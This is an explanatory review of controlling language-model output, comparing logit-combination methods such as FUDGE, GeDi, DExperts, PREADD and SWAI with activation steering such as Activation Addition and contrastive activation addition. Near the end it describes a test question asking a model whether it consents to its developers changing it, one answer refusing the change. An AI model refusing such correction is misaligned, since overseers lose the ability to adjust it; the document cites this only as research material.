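# Steering language models through activations and sparse autoencoder features, compared with combining next-token scores

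## Where generation can be changed and how the result is measured

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Controlled text generation steers this process toward a chosen attribute of the text, such as positive sentiment, low toxicity, an easy reading level or the topic of weddings. Familiar methods include rewording the prompt and training the model further. Two other families of methods change neither the prompt nor the model's weights. Logit combination changes the scores just before the model picks a token. Activation steering acts earlier, changing the vectors of numbers from which the model computes those scores.

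### The path of a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in full. The model first looks up each input token in an embedding matrix, which supplies a vector of $d$ numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so that the vector after layer $l$ is

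$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream itself does no computing. Layers read from it by a linear projection and write to it by addition, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The addition is useful for steering because an extra vector can be added to the stream in the same way that layers add their outputs, and later layers process the sum like any other.

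After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one column per vocabulary token, so the product is one number per token, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the token probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the last logit by 2 changes the probabilities to about 42%, 16% and 42%. The first two tokens become less likely even though their logits did not change, and the ratio between their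 probabilities stays the same.

The model then either picks the most probable token or samples one from the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the cycle. It reuses the keys and values already computed for earlier positions, which are the vectors attention blocks use to retrieve information about past tokens. A change to the hidden state at one position can therefore affect everything the model writes afterwards.

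### Four places to intervene

The first place on this path is the prompt, which determines the input tokens. (Soft prompting, a variant, trains the input vectors directly instead of using words.) The second is the weights, the numbers in all of these matrices, which developers change by fine-tuning (training the model on further examples). The third and fourth are the hidden states and the logits, which a program can alter while the model runs. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) classifies the methods in much the same way.

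*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing a different starting point in it, and steering to deflecting the path across it. The comparison leaves out changes to the logits, which happen after the path for that token has ended. Changing the logits affects which token the model picks but not the hidden states that produced them, so it influences later steps only through that token. A change to a hidden state can also affect later steps through the stored keys and values, even when the model picks the same token.

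### Why a concept may be a direction

Adding a fixed vector can strengthen a concept only if the model represents that concept, at least roughly, as a direction in the space of hidden states. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it, a hidden state is a weighted sum

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

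where $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which the text expresses it. To raise $a_i$, one adds a multiple of $w_i$. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. Most of the network's computation is multiplication by matrices, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a concept stored in a more tangled form would take several layers to unpack.

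The evidence favours a weak version of the hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list studies that found directions for concepts such as sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning. They also list counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which refute the strong claim that every concept is a direction. The theoretical proofs they review cover only the last layer, while steering usually acts on earlier layers. The result can also depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the hidden state) reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white, but 99% when researchers labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead. The weak version is enough for steering, which needs a usable direction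 only for the attribute being changed, but researchers have to establish that direction case by case.

Steering would be even simpler if each concept had its own neuron that one could turn up. Some neurons do work this way. Ostermann and colleagues cite the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, which let researchers set the sentiment of generated text by fixing one value. More often, a neuron mixes concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

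The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a small network had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important, at right angles, when all five were present most of the time, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent nine times in ten. Superposition causes interference, which means that pushing the hidden state along one direction also moves it slightly along neighbouring directions.

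*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are present at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store them all and read each one out linearly. For a fixed $k$, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper's framework also separates the direction that writes a concept into the hidden state from the direction that reads it out. These directions can differ, so a direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly.

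Both kinds of activation steering work around neurons that mix several concepts. A steering vector is a single direction for one concept, and the user typically derives that direction from examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers hope that many features match concepts a person would recognise.

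### Base and instruction-tuned models

How much these methods improve on simply asking for the attribute depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it may respond to a request for a polite letter with the letter or with another similar request. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions and good responses to them. Developers often then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a reward model on people's preferences and then train the language model to score well on it.

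Much of the early work on control used base models such as GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, where prompting is a weak baseline. In one comparison that Turner and colleagues report, prompting raised the toxicity of OPT's output from 0.134 to 0.200. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, uses instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can seem an unfair baseline there, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable complaint for research into representations, but someone who has to control a deployed chatbot needs to know how steering compares with prompting on such a model.

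### Measuring the attribute and the damage

To show that a method controls an attribute of the text, researchers need to measure at least how often the attribute appears and how much the text otherwise gets worse. They have mostly measured how often the attribute appears with classifiers, which are separate models trained on labelled text. Turner and colleagues scored sentiment with the classifier SiEBERT and toxicity with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1.

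Perspective became the standard tool for measuring toxicity, but Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. When other researchers rescored a common set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. Two toxicity figures from different years may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the method under test. Nobody will be able to check this after 31 December 2026, the last day of service given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The scores also do not correspond to severity or to the share of people who would object.

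For the damage, the traditional measure is perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the scoring model gives to the token at position $t$ after reading everything before it. For a text of $T$ tokens the perplexity is the geometric mean of the values $1/q_t$:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{q_1 \, q_2 \cdots q_T}\right)^{1/T}.$$

If the scoring model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Steering that breaks the grammar usually raises perplexity, so papers report it as a stand-in for poor fluency. But dull or looping text can have low perplexity. In the examples of *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the texts with the lowest perplexity were one that repeated itself and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports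 a perplexity of 23.69 for human writing and 9.03 for the output of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, with GPT-2 as the scorer. A fluent sentence may also have the wrong meaning, and perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable.

Recent work relies more on LLM judges, language models that grade the text against written criteria. In AxBench the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: how well the response incorporates the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The score of a response is the harmonic mean

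$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero when any grade is zero. Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg and the steered model replies with two elegant paragraphs about the Golden Gate Bridge. The grades might be 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. An ordinary average would be 1.33. The harmonic mean is 0, the same as for gibberish. With grades of 2, 2 and 1 it would be 1.5.

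A response scores 0 if any of its grades is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. A method with an average of 0.4 has therefore failed completely on at least one criterion in at least 60% of its responses.

### Plug and Play Language Models and the split that followed

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early and influential way to control a language model without retraining it. The method uses the fact that the probability of a text $x$ given an attribute $a$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$. The language model supplies $p(x)$, and a small attribute model supplies $p(a \mid x)$. The attribute model can be as simple as a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier.

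For each new token, the procedure runs the language model forward and computes how likely the attribute is. It then computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored keys and values would raise that likelihood, and shifts the keys and values in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times. A second term in the gradient keeps the predictions close to those of the unmodified model, since otherwise the text soon degenerates. The model recomputes its logits from the shifted keys and values, and the procedure blends the resulting probabilities with the original ones and samples a token.

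Human raters judged 11.1% of unmodified outputs from a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to be on topic, compared with 46.9% when its hidden states were shifted. Shifting lowered fluency from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Choosing the best of several unmodified outputs raised the on-topic rate to 15.8%, and combining shifting with choosing raised it to 51.7%. The experiment's closest method to logit combination was weighted decoding, which directly raises the probability of words on a topic list. It reached 35.7%, while shifting and choosing together reached 47.8% in the same comparison.

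Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting its output. Their topic results support this, though the baseline could promote only words on a list. Their sentiment results support it less clearly. Shifting the hidden states produced the right sentiment in 39.6% of outputs and cut fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, while choosing among unmodified outputs produced it in 41.5%. Only combining the two methods worked well, at 73.7%. These results are dated and come from a small base model. In AxBench, prompting beat every steering method on much more capable models.

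The gradient steps required a lot of computation for each token, and later methods avoided them in two ways. Some still change the hidden states, but use a fixed vector instead of calculating a new change at every token. Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues, 2023) gets its vector by subtracting the hidden states for one prompt from those for another, and sparse autoencoders later provided thousands of ready-made directions. Others change the model's output. GeDi, which *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes among the successors, trains small language models on text of known classes and uses the contrast between them to guide the large model. DExperts (2021) adds to the large model's logits the difference between those of two small models, one fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute and the other on text with its opposite.

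## Controlling an attribute by combining next-token scores

Logit combination keeps the model's own scores and adds a second number to each candidate token. Bayes' rule gives the number to add. Let $x_{<t}$ be the text so far, $x_t$ a candidate for the next token and $a$ the wanted attribute. Then

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it drops out. Taking logarithms and putting a weight $\lambda$ on the attribute term gives a rule that every method below follows in some form:

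$$\text{score}(x_t) = \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda \log P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t).$$

The first term is the model's logit, up to a constant that all tokens share. The second measures how likely the text is to have the attribute if this token comes next. At $\lambda = 1$, the rule gives exactly the model's distribution given the attribute. A larger $\lambda$ favors the attribute more strongly but no longer gives that distribution.

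The second term is hard to compute because the attribute belongs to the finished text, and whether a review is positive, for example, depends on words the model has not written yet. Computing the term exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{94}$ continuations. All the methods therefore approximate this term, and they differ mainly in what they use to approximate it.

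### Classifiers for unfinished text

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, estimate the term with a classifier trained on unfinished text. They cut each training text off after every token and give each fragment the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which applies the method to text difficulty, points out that an ordinary classifier of finished text cannot make this prediction. At each step, FUDGE takes the model's 200 most likely tokens, runs the classifier on the text extended by each one, and adds the log probability of the attribute to that token's score.

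One of their tests was to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added up the three log probabilities. GPT-2 Medium never met all three requirements unaided. With FUDGE it met them 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version and zero for Plug and Play Language Models. In one success the line had to rhyme with "fear", and the model wrote "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. Perplexity rose from 44 to 71. (Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, so the check was a narrow one.)

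Adding log probabilities this way assumes that the attributes are independent given the text. That is roughly true of metre and rhyme, but for politeness and formality, adding them would count some of the same evidence twice.

A classifier has to process every candidate token separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get around this with a class-conditional language model, a small model trained on texts that each begin with a label such as "positive" or "negative". They run it once with the wanted label $a$ and once with the opposite label $\bar a$. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule turns the two sets of predictions into a classification of every possible next token at once:

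$$P(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(x_{\le t} \mid a)}{P(x_{\le t} \mid a) + P(x_{\le t} \mid \bar a)}.$$

In practice they also adjust for the length of the text, use a weight above 1, and delete candidates that score badly on the attribute.

Contrasting two labels also reduces the influence of the small model's training topic. A model trained on film reviews gives extra probability to words like "cinematic" under both labels, so most of that effect cancels out and the difference in sentiment remains. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from their small model, the output tended to become a film review whatever the prompt. When they used the same model to guide GPT-2 XL, human raters found that the output still read like a book and had the intended tone.

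### The difference between two models

DExperts, by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, skips the classification step. Of its two small models, the expert is the one fine-tuned on text with the attribute and the anti-expert the one fine-tuned on the opposite. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new logits are

$$z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-).$$

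This is still a version of Bayes' rule. If the two small models were perfect, the difference $z^+ - z^-$ would equal, up to a constant, the log odds that the text has the attribute once the token is added. GeDi instead uses the log probability, which, unlike the log odds, has an upper limit of zero, so a token gains little once the text is almost certain to have the attribute.

Suppose a review begins "The film was", and the model is choosing among four tokens. The experts raise the score of "great", slightly raise that of "fine", lower that of "awful" and leave that of "the" unchanged.

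| Token | Model's probability | Expert minus anti-expert | Result at $\alpha = 1$ | Result at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.10 | +1.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| fine | 0.30 | +0.2 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| awful | 0.20 | −1.5 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| the | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The third column of numbers is each probability multiplied by $e$ raised to the difference, then rescaled so that the results add up to 1. For "great" this is $0.10 \times e^{1.5} \approx 0.45$, divided by a total of 1.26. Doubling $\alpha$ squares the multiplier, which for "great" rises from 4.5 to 20. The word "fine" loses probability at both strengths, even though its multiplier is above 1, because the multiplier for "great" is larger. The neutral word "the" falls from 0.40 to 0.14 at the doubled strength, so strong control can damage grammar even when it lowers no grammatical word's score directly.

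Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of each. The unmodified model produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. GeDi reduced this to 22% and DExperts to 13%. Perplexity was 25 for the unmodified model, 60 with GeDi and 32 with DExperts. The effect was smaller when human raters compared single continuations. They judged DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The two results are compatible because most continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, and the automatic measure counts a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic.

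The experts can be much smaller than the model they steer. Experts built on GPT-2 Small reduced toxicity slightly more than those built on GPT-2 Large, but perplexity was higher (38 against 32). Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which gave them only the 100 highest log probabilities. Steering cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. Fine-tuning the pair on about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of harmless text was enough to reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level.

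### One model under two prompts

A separate expert is unnecessary if the model can play both parts. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, run the same model on the text with and without an added prefix $c$, and use the difference between the two predictions:

$$\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \alpha\,\bigl[\log P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) - \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr].$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the prefix has no effect, and at $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to ordinary prompting. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever the prefix changes. Negative values reverse the effect, so a prefix that *encourages* toxicity reduces it when $\alpha = -1$. The expression in brackets equals $\log P(c \mid x_{\le t})$ up to a constant, by Bayes' rule, so the model itself provides the attribute term with no additional training.

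Pei and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, a base model, with 1,000 highly toxic prompts. The average toxicity of the continuations fell from 0.375 to 0.299, compared with 0.355 for FUDGE. An ordinary instruction not to be toxic raised average toxicity to 0.441. Human raters labelled 44% of the controlled continuations toxic, down from 56%, and 57% fluent, down from 62%. On 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, the advantage over FUDGE disappeared, with average toxicity of 0.134 for the same prefix and 0.128 for FUDGE. In a sentiment test with $\alpha = 2$, the share of negative film reviews that the model continued positively rose from 14% to 62%, compared with 37% for prompting alone and 55% for FUDGE.

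Classifier-free guidance uses the same formula. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took it from image generation, where it makes pictures follow their captions more closely, and applied it to the whole prompt. They also replaced the prediction without a prompt by one under a "negative prompt" $\bar c$, which describes what to move away from:

$$\log P(x_t \mid \bar c, x_{<t}) + \gamma\,\bigl[\log P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t}) - \log P(x_t \mid \bar c, x_{<t})\bigr].$$

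In one example, a chatbot instructed to answer enthusiastically gave a flat account of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but at $\gamma = 5$ its answer began with "Oh my goodness!" In a blind test, human raters preferred the guided chatbot 75% of the time. Guidance also helped on tasks that didn't involve style. At $\gamma = 1.5$, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 74% to 81%. On arithmetic problems, a little guidance raised accuracy, but a lot made the model's reasoning worse and lowered accuracy, even though its answers were still in the right format.

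### Formulas for several attributes

If each source of control is a list of log probabilities, they can all be added together. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, introduce a small formula language for writing such sums. FUDGE becomes $M + C$, where $M$ is the model and $C$ a classifier. PREADD becomes $M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}$, where $M_{\text{toxic}}$ is the same model under a toxic prompt. They derive the formulas from the optimisation problem of finding the distribution that is as close as possible to the positive terms and as far as possible from the negative ones. The solution is a weighted average of the log probabilities, so the sum is divided by the total of the weights. For the second formula that total is 0.4, which gives PREADD with $\alpha = -1.5$.

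Their main addition is a union operator, which takes the larger of two probabilities for each token. They use it to make subtraction more selective, as in

$$M - 0.96\,\text{union}(M_{\text{toxic}}, M).$$

For a token that the toxic prompt does not make more likely, the union is $M$, and dividing by 0.04 restores the original score. For other tokens, the formula becomes $\log M - 24\,(\log M_{\text{toxic}} - \log M)$. A token that the toxic prompt makes 10% more likely drops to about a tenth of its original weight. Applying this strength to the whole vocabulary would ruin the text.

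In the test, models wrote replies to 2,000 toxic messages from a 4chan forum. With Llama-2-13b, the average toxicity was 0.288 without control, 0.234 with FUDGE, 0.208 with PREADD and 0.201 with the union formula. Adding a classifier to the union formula reduced it to 0.172, with lower perplexity than the uncontrolled model. Without the classifier, the union formula improved only slightly on PREADD. When GPT-4 compared their replies, it preferred the union's in 40% of cases and PREADD's in 38%. The margin was somewhat wider on the two other models tested.

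Dekoninck and colleagues also combined several attributes in a chatbot. One formula mixed a happy tone, simple language and talk of sports, and another mixed formality, simplicity and educational content. They varied one weight at a time over 1,000 tasks. Each attribute grew steadily and mostly linearly with its weight. The exception was sports, which hardly appeared until its relative weight passed 1 and then exceeded what a prompt could achieve. An instruction such as "be a bit more formal" can't be adjusted numerically in this way. The highest perplexity of any combination was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the single prompts.

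### The same methods on instruction-tuned models

Most of the figures so far come from base models that are now several generations old, and instruction tuning has changed the comparison. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) had three people rate each output from 1 to 10 for fluency and for how well it met the constraint, using 50 prompts for most tasks.

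On Mistral-7B-Instruct, asking for harmless text scored 7.86 for non-toxicity, compared with 7.35 for FUDGE. Asking for a positive tone scored 8.11, compared with 7.49 for FUDGE. When the topic was world news, the request scored 7.89 for topic and 7.72 for fluency, while DExperts scored 7.20 and 6.40. The methods still beat generation without control, but the plain request did better on nearly every task of style or topic, even though Ashok and Póczos did not try to refine its wording.

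### Word statistics from labelled text

SWAI, published in January 2026, goes back to base models and replaces the trained expert with a table of word counts. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, start from texts sorted into classes, such as news articles written for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers. For each token $v$ they compute the log odds of meeting it in the target class, subtract its log odds in all the other classes together, and call the difference $s(v)$. They then divide by the standard error:

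$$z(v) = \frac{s(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_{\text{target}}(v)} + \dfrac{1}{n_{\text{other}}(v)}}}$$

where the two $n$'s are the token's counts, slightly smoothed. The division keeps rare tokens from scoring high by accident. It also favours common words with a modest lean over rare words with a strong one. The top tokens for elementary text include "people", "very" and "money", and those for advanced text include "being", "which" and "rather".

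During generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest $z$. The table determines only which tokens get this fixed bonus. In the film example, if "great" and "fine" got the bonus, the probabilities would become 0.19, 0.56, 0.08 and 0.17. "Fine" would stay three times as likely as "great", whereas DExperts reverses their order.

An and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the output. The reading-level and politeness results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

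| Method | Reading level: accuracy | Reading level: perplexity | Politeness: accuracy | Politeness: perplexity | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 | 50.3% | 0.010 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 | 52.6% | 0.461 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 | 76.9% | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 | 78.3% | 0.552 |

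SWAI is the only method in the table that clearly controls reading level, since guessing among the three levels would give 33%. Its lead elsewhere is less clear, because DExperts has lower perplexity on politeness and a higher F1 on toxicity. F1 combines the share of texts labelled toxic that were meant to be toxic with the share of texts meant to be toxic that were labelled toxic.

Several checks support the reading-level result. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens without changing anything else, accuracy for the individual levels fell by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they used the table for a different level, accuracy for elementary text fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The control therefore comes from the word statistics and not from disturbing the logits in general. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second judge, accuracy was 85.2%. Three human raters recognised the intended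 level in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts, which is well above chance but lower than GPT-4o's figure. Judging by these percentages, they seem to have rated only 17 texts per level.

Accuracy depended a good deal on the strength of the bias. It was 64.7% at 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell again at 2.0 and 2.5, so the headline figure is the best of four settings tried on the same task. The maximum length also differed by level, at 650, 800 and 1,000 tokens, which may have helped the judge tell the levels apart. This difference cannot explain the whole result, because the limits stayed the same when the table was shuffled.

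The baselines are the weakest part of the study. Both Llama models were base models, which handicaps prompting for the reason Ashok and Póczos's results show, so the 47-point gap is weak evidence about a chatbot that can follow a request for simple English. DExperts' scores on reading level (accuracy 35.06%, average precision 33.33%, average F1 0.173) are what would result if every test text had the same target level, in which case the test did not cover all three levels. Its accuracies on reading level and politeness also correspond to whole numbers of texts out of 77. If there were 77 texts, the margin of error on politeness is about 10 points either way, and SWAI's 8-point lead could be chance. An and colleagues included no activation-steering method in the comparison.

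### Where combined scores go wrong

The most common failure is choosing a token that signals the attribute but does not fit the sentence. Suppose the film example had a fifth token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because it would be ungrammatical there. If the experts' scores favoured it by 5, its probability would rise to about 1% at $\alpha = 1$ and 43% at $\alpha = 2$. Pei and colleagues saw this failure in practice, and their text tended to become incoherent once $\alpha$ went above about 2.5 or below about −2.5.

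The remedy is to discard the model's unlikely tokens *before* adding the second signal, because the signal may move a token that doesn't fit the context near the top of the list. DExperts, FUDGE and SWAI do this. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the same safeguard to classifier-free guidance by excluding any token whose probability is too low under the ordinary prompt. Control can then only choose among the remaining tokens. If none of them has the attribute, a larger $\alpha$ will not help.

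A second group of failures comes from the classifiers and experts that supply the scores. In a test of gender stereotypes, Pei and colleagues trained FUDGE's classifier on 792 examples, and the measure of bias was 0.201 with and without it. An expert trained on a narrow set of texts steers the output toward their subject as well as their attitude. Liu and colleagues found that their positive expert, used alone, steered everything toward films, so they subtract the scores of an anti-expert also trained on film reviews. The anti-expert alone is not enough either, because most ways of moving away from negative text do not lead to positive text. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the full pair produced positive text 36% of the time, and the anti-expert alone only 4%.

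Even a good expert model may give no useful guidance at a particular step. *CoGate* (2026), a study of secure code generation, points out that the difference between two models' scores does not show how confident either model is. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, the token gets the same bonus as if the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.40.

These methods choose one token at a time and cannot revise earlier choices. This limits SWAI the most, because its table gives "great" the same score after "The film was" as after "The film was not". Experts and classifiers consider the preceding words but still only estimate how the sentence will continue. NeuroLogic A*esque decoding, one of the methods that Ashok and Póczos tested, drafts the most likely continuation of each candidate and scores the draft. When asked for exactly two sentences, it succeeded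 every time, compared with 92% for prompting. When asked for exactly ten words, it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 14% for prompting. *TRACE Back from the Future* avoids drafting by using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text that allows an efficient calculation of the sum over all continuations.

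## Building a steering vector from contrasting text

Activation steering needs no second model, classifier or word table while the model writes, only a steering vector to add to the hidden states. The vector usually comes from a comparison. One collects texts that have the attribute and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, and records a hidden state from the same layer for each text. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the averages of the two groups, the program replaces each hidden state $h$ at that layer during generation by

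$$h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar h^+ - \bar h^-,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Anything the two groups share, such as their language, appears in both averages and drops out. Anything else that differs between them stays in, wanted or not.

### One pair of prompts

Activation Addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The user also chooses a layer $l$ and a strength $c$.

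1. Pad the shorter prompt on the right with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the hidden states that enter layer $l$, one per token.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, position by position. This gives a short sequence of vectors, one for each token of the padded prompts.
4. Multiply the sequence by $c$.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer $l$, add the sequence to the hidden states of the first tokens, and let the model continue.

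Turner and colleagues always lined the sequence up with the start of the user's prompt. Adding it further along steered more strongly, but adding it at the last token reliably broke the syntax. The tokens the model generates receive no vector, so the change affects them only through the keys and values stored for the prompt. Spacing and capitalization also matter because they can change how a word is split into tokens. GPT-2 has a single token for "weddings" with a space in front, but splits "Weddings" into "W", "edd" and "ings".

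In their main example, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and had GPT-2-XL continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". They counted a completion as a success if it contained a word such as "bride", "married" or "honeymoon". About 2% of unsteered completions succeeded, compared with more than 90% when they added the vector at layer 6, the best layer. This was a favourable case, since they had picked that opening to give the model a chance to bring up weddings. When they tried other topics after a generic opening, at twice the strength, relevance rose by only 5–20%, except for "art", where any gain was smaller.

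Subtracting a blank prompt worked for steering toward weddings but not toward love. With "Love" minus a blank, the model continued "I hate you because" with insults. With "Love" minus "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful". A plausible reason is that "Love" and "Hate" share many features, since both are short words for strong feelings about someone. Subtracting a blank leaves those shared features in the vector, whereas subtracting "Hate" leaves mainly the difference in sentiment.

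The steering vector contains more than the embeddings of the words used to build it. Turner and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "Calm" from that of "Anger", before any layer had processed them, and added the result at layer 20. The text hardly became angrier. When they instead added the difference between the two words' activations at layer 20, the text became abusive, so most of the steering effect must come from processing in the earlier layers.

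One pair is a small sample, though, and Turner and colleagues found their pairs by trial and error. The anger vector failed when they repeated the experiment on Llama-1-13B, and a vector meant to make GPT-2-XL follow the word "goose" with a scream produced broken text. These models are several generations old. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a more robust version on Gemma 3 27B, which also works for concepts that have no natural opposite. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, and subtracts the average hidden state for 100 unrelated nouns. The vectors for 500 concepts were on average nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that the subtraction removed most of what the prompts shared.

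### The average of many pairs

Contrastive activation addition replaces the single pair with hundreds. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their pairs from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A accepts the change and answer B refuses it. Both halves of a pair contain the whole question and differ only in the letter at the end. If $h(q, c)$ is the hidden state at the letter when question $q$ ends with answer $c$, the vector is

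$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ h(q_i, c_i^+) - h(q_i, c_i^-) \right].$$

During generation, the program adds this one vector at every position after the user's prompt.

The method assumes that the hidden state at the letter reflects the answer's meaning as well as the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by plotting the hidden states in two dimensions. The points always separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusing requests, the separation by behaviour appeared suddenly at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat. A vector from an earlier layer would probably have little effect on the behaviour.

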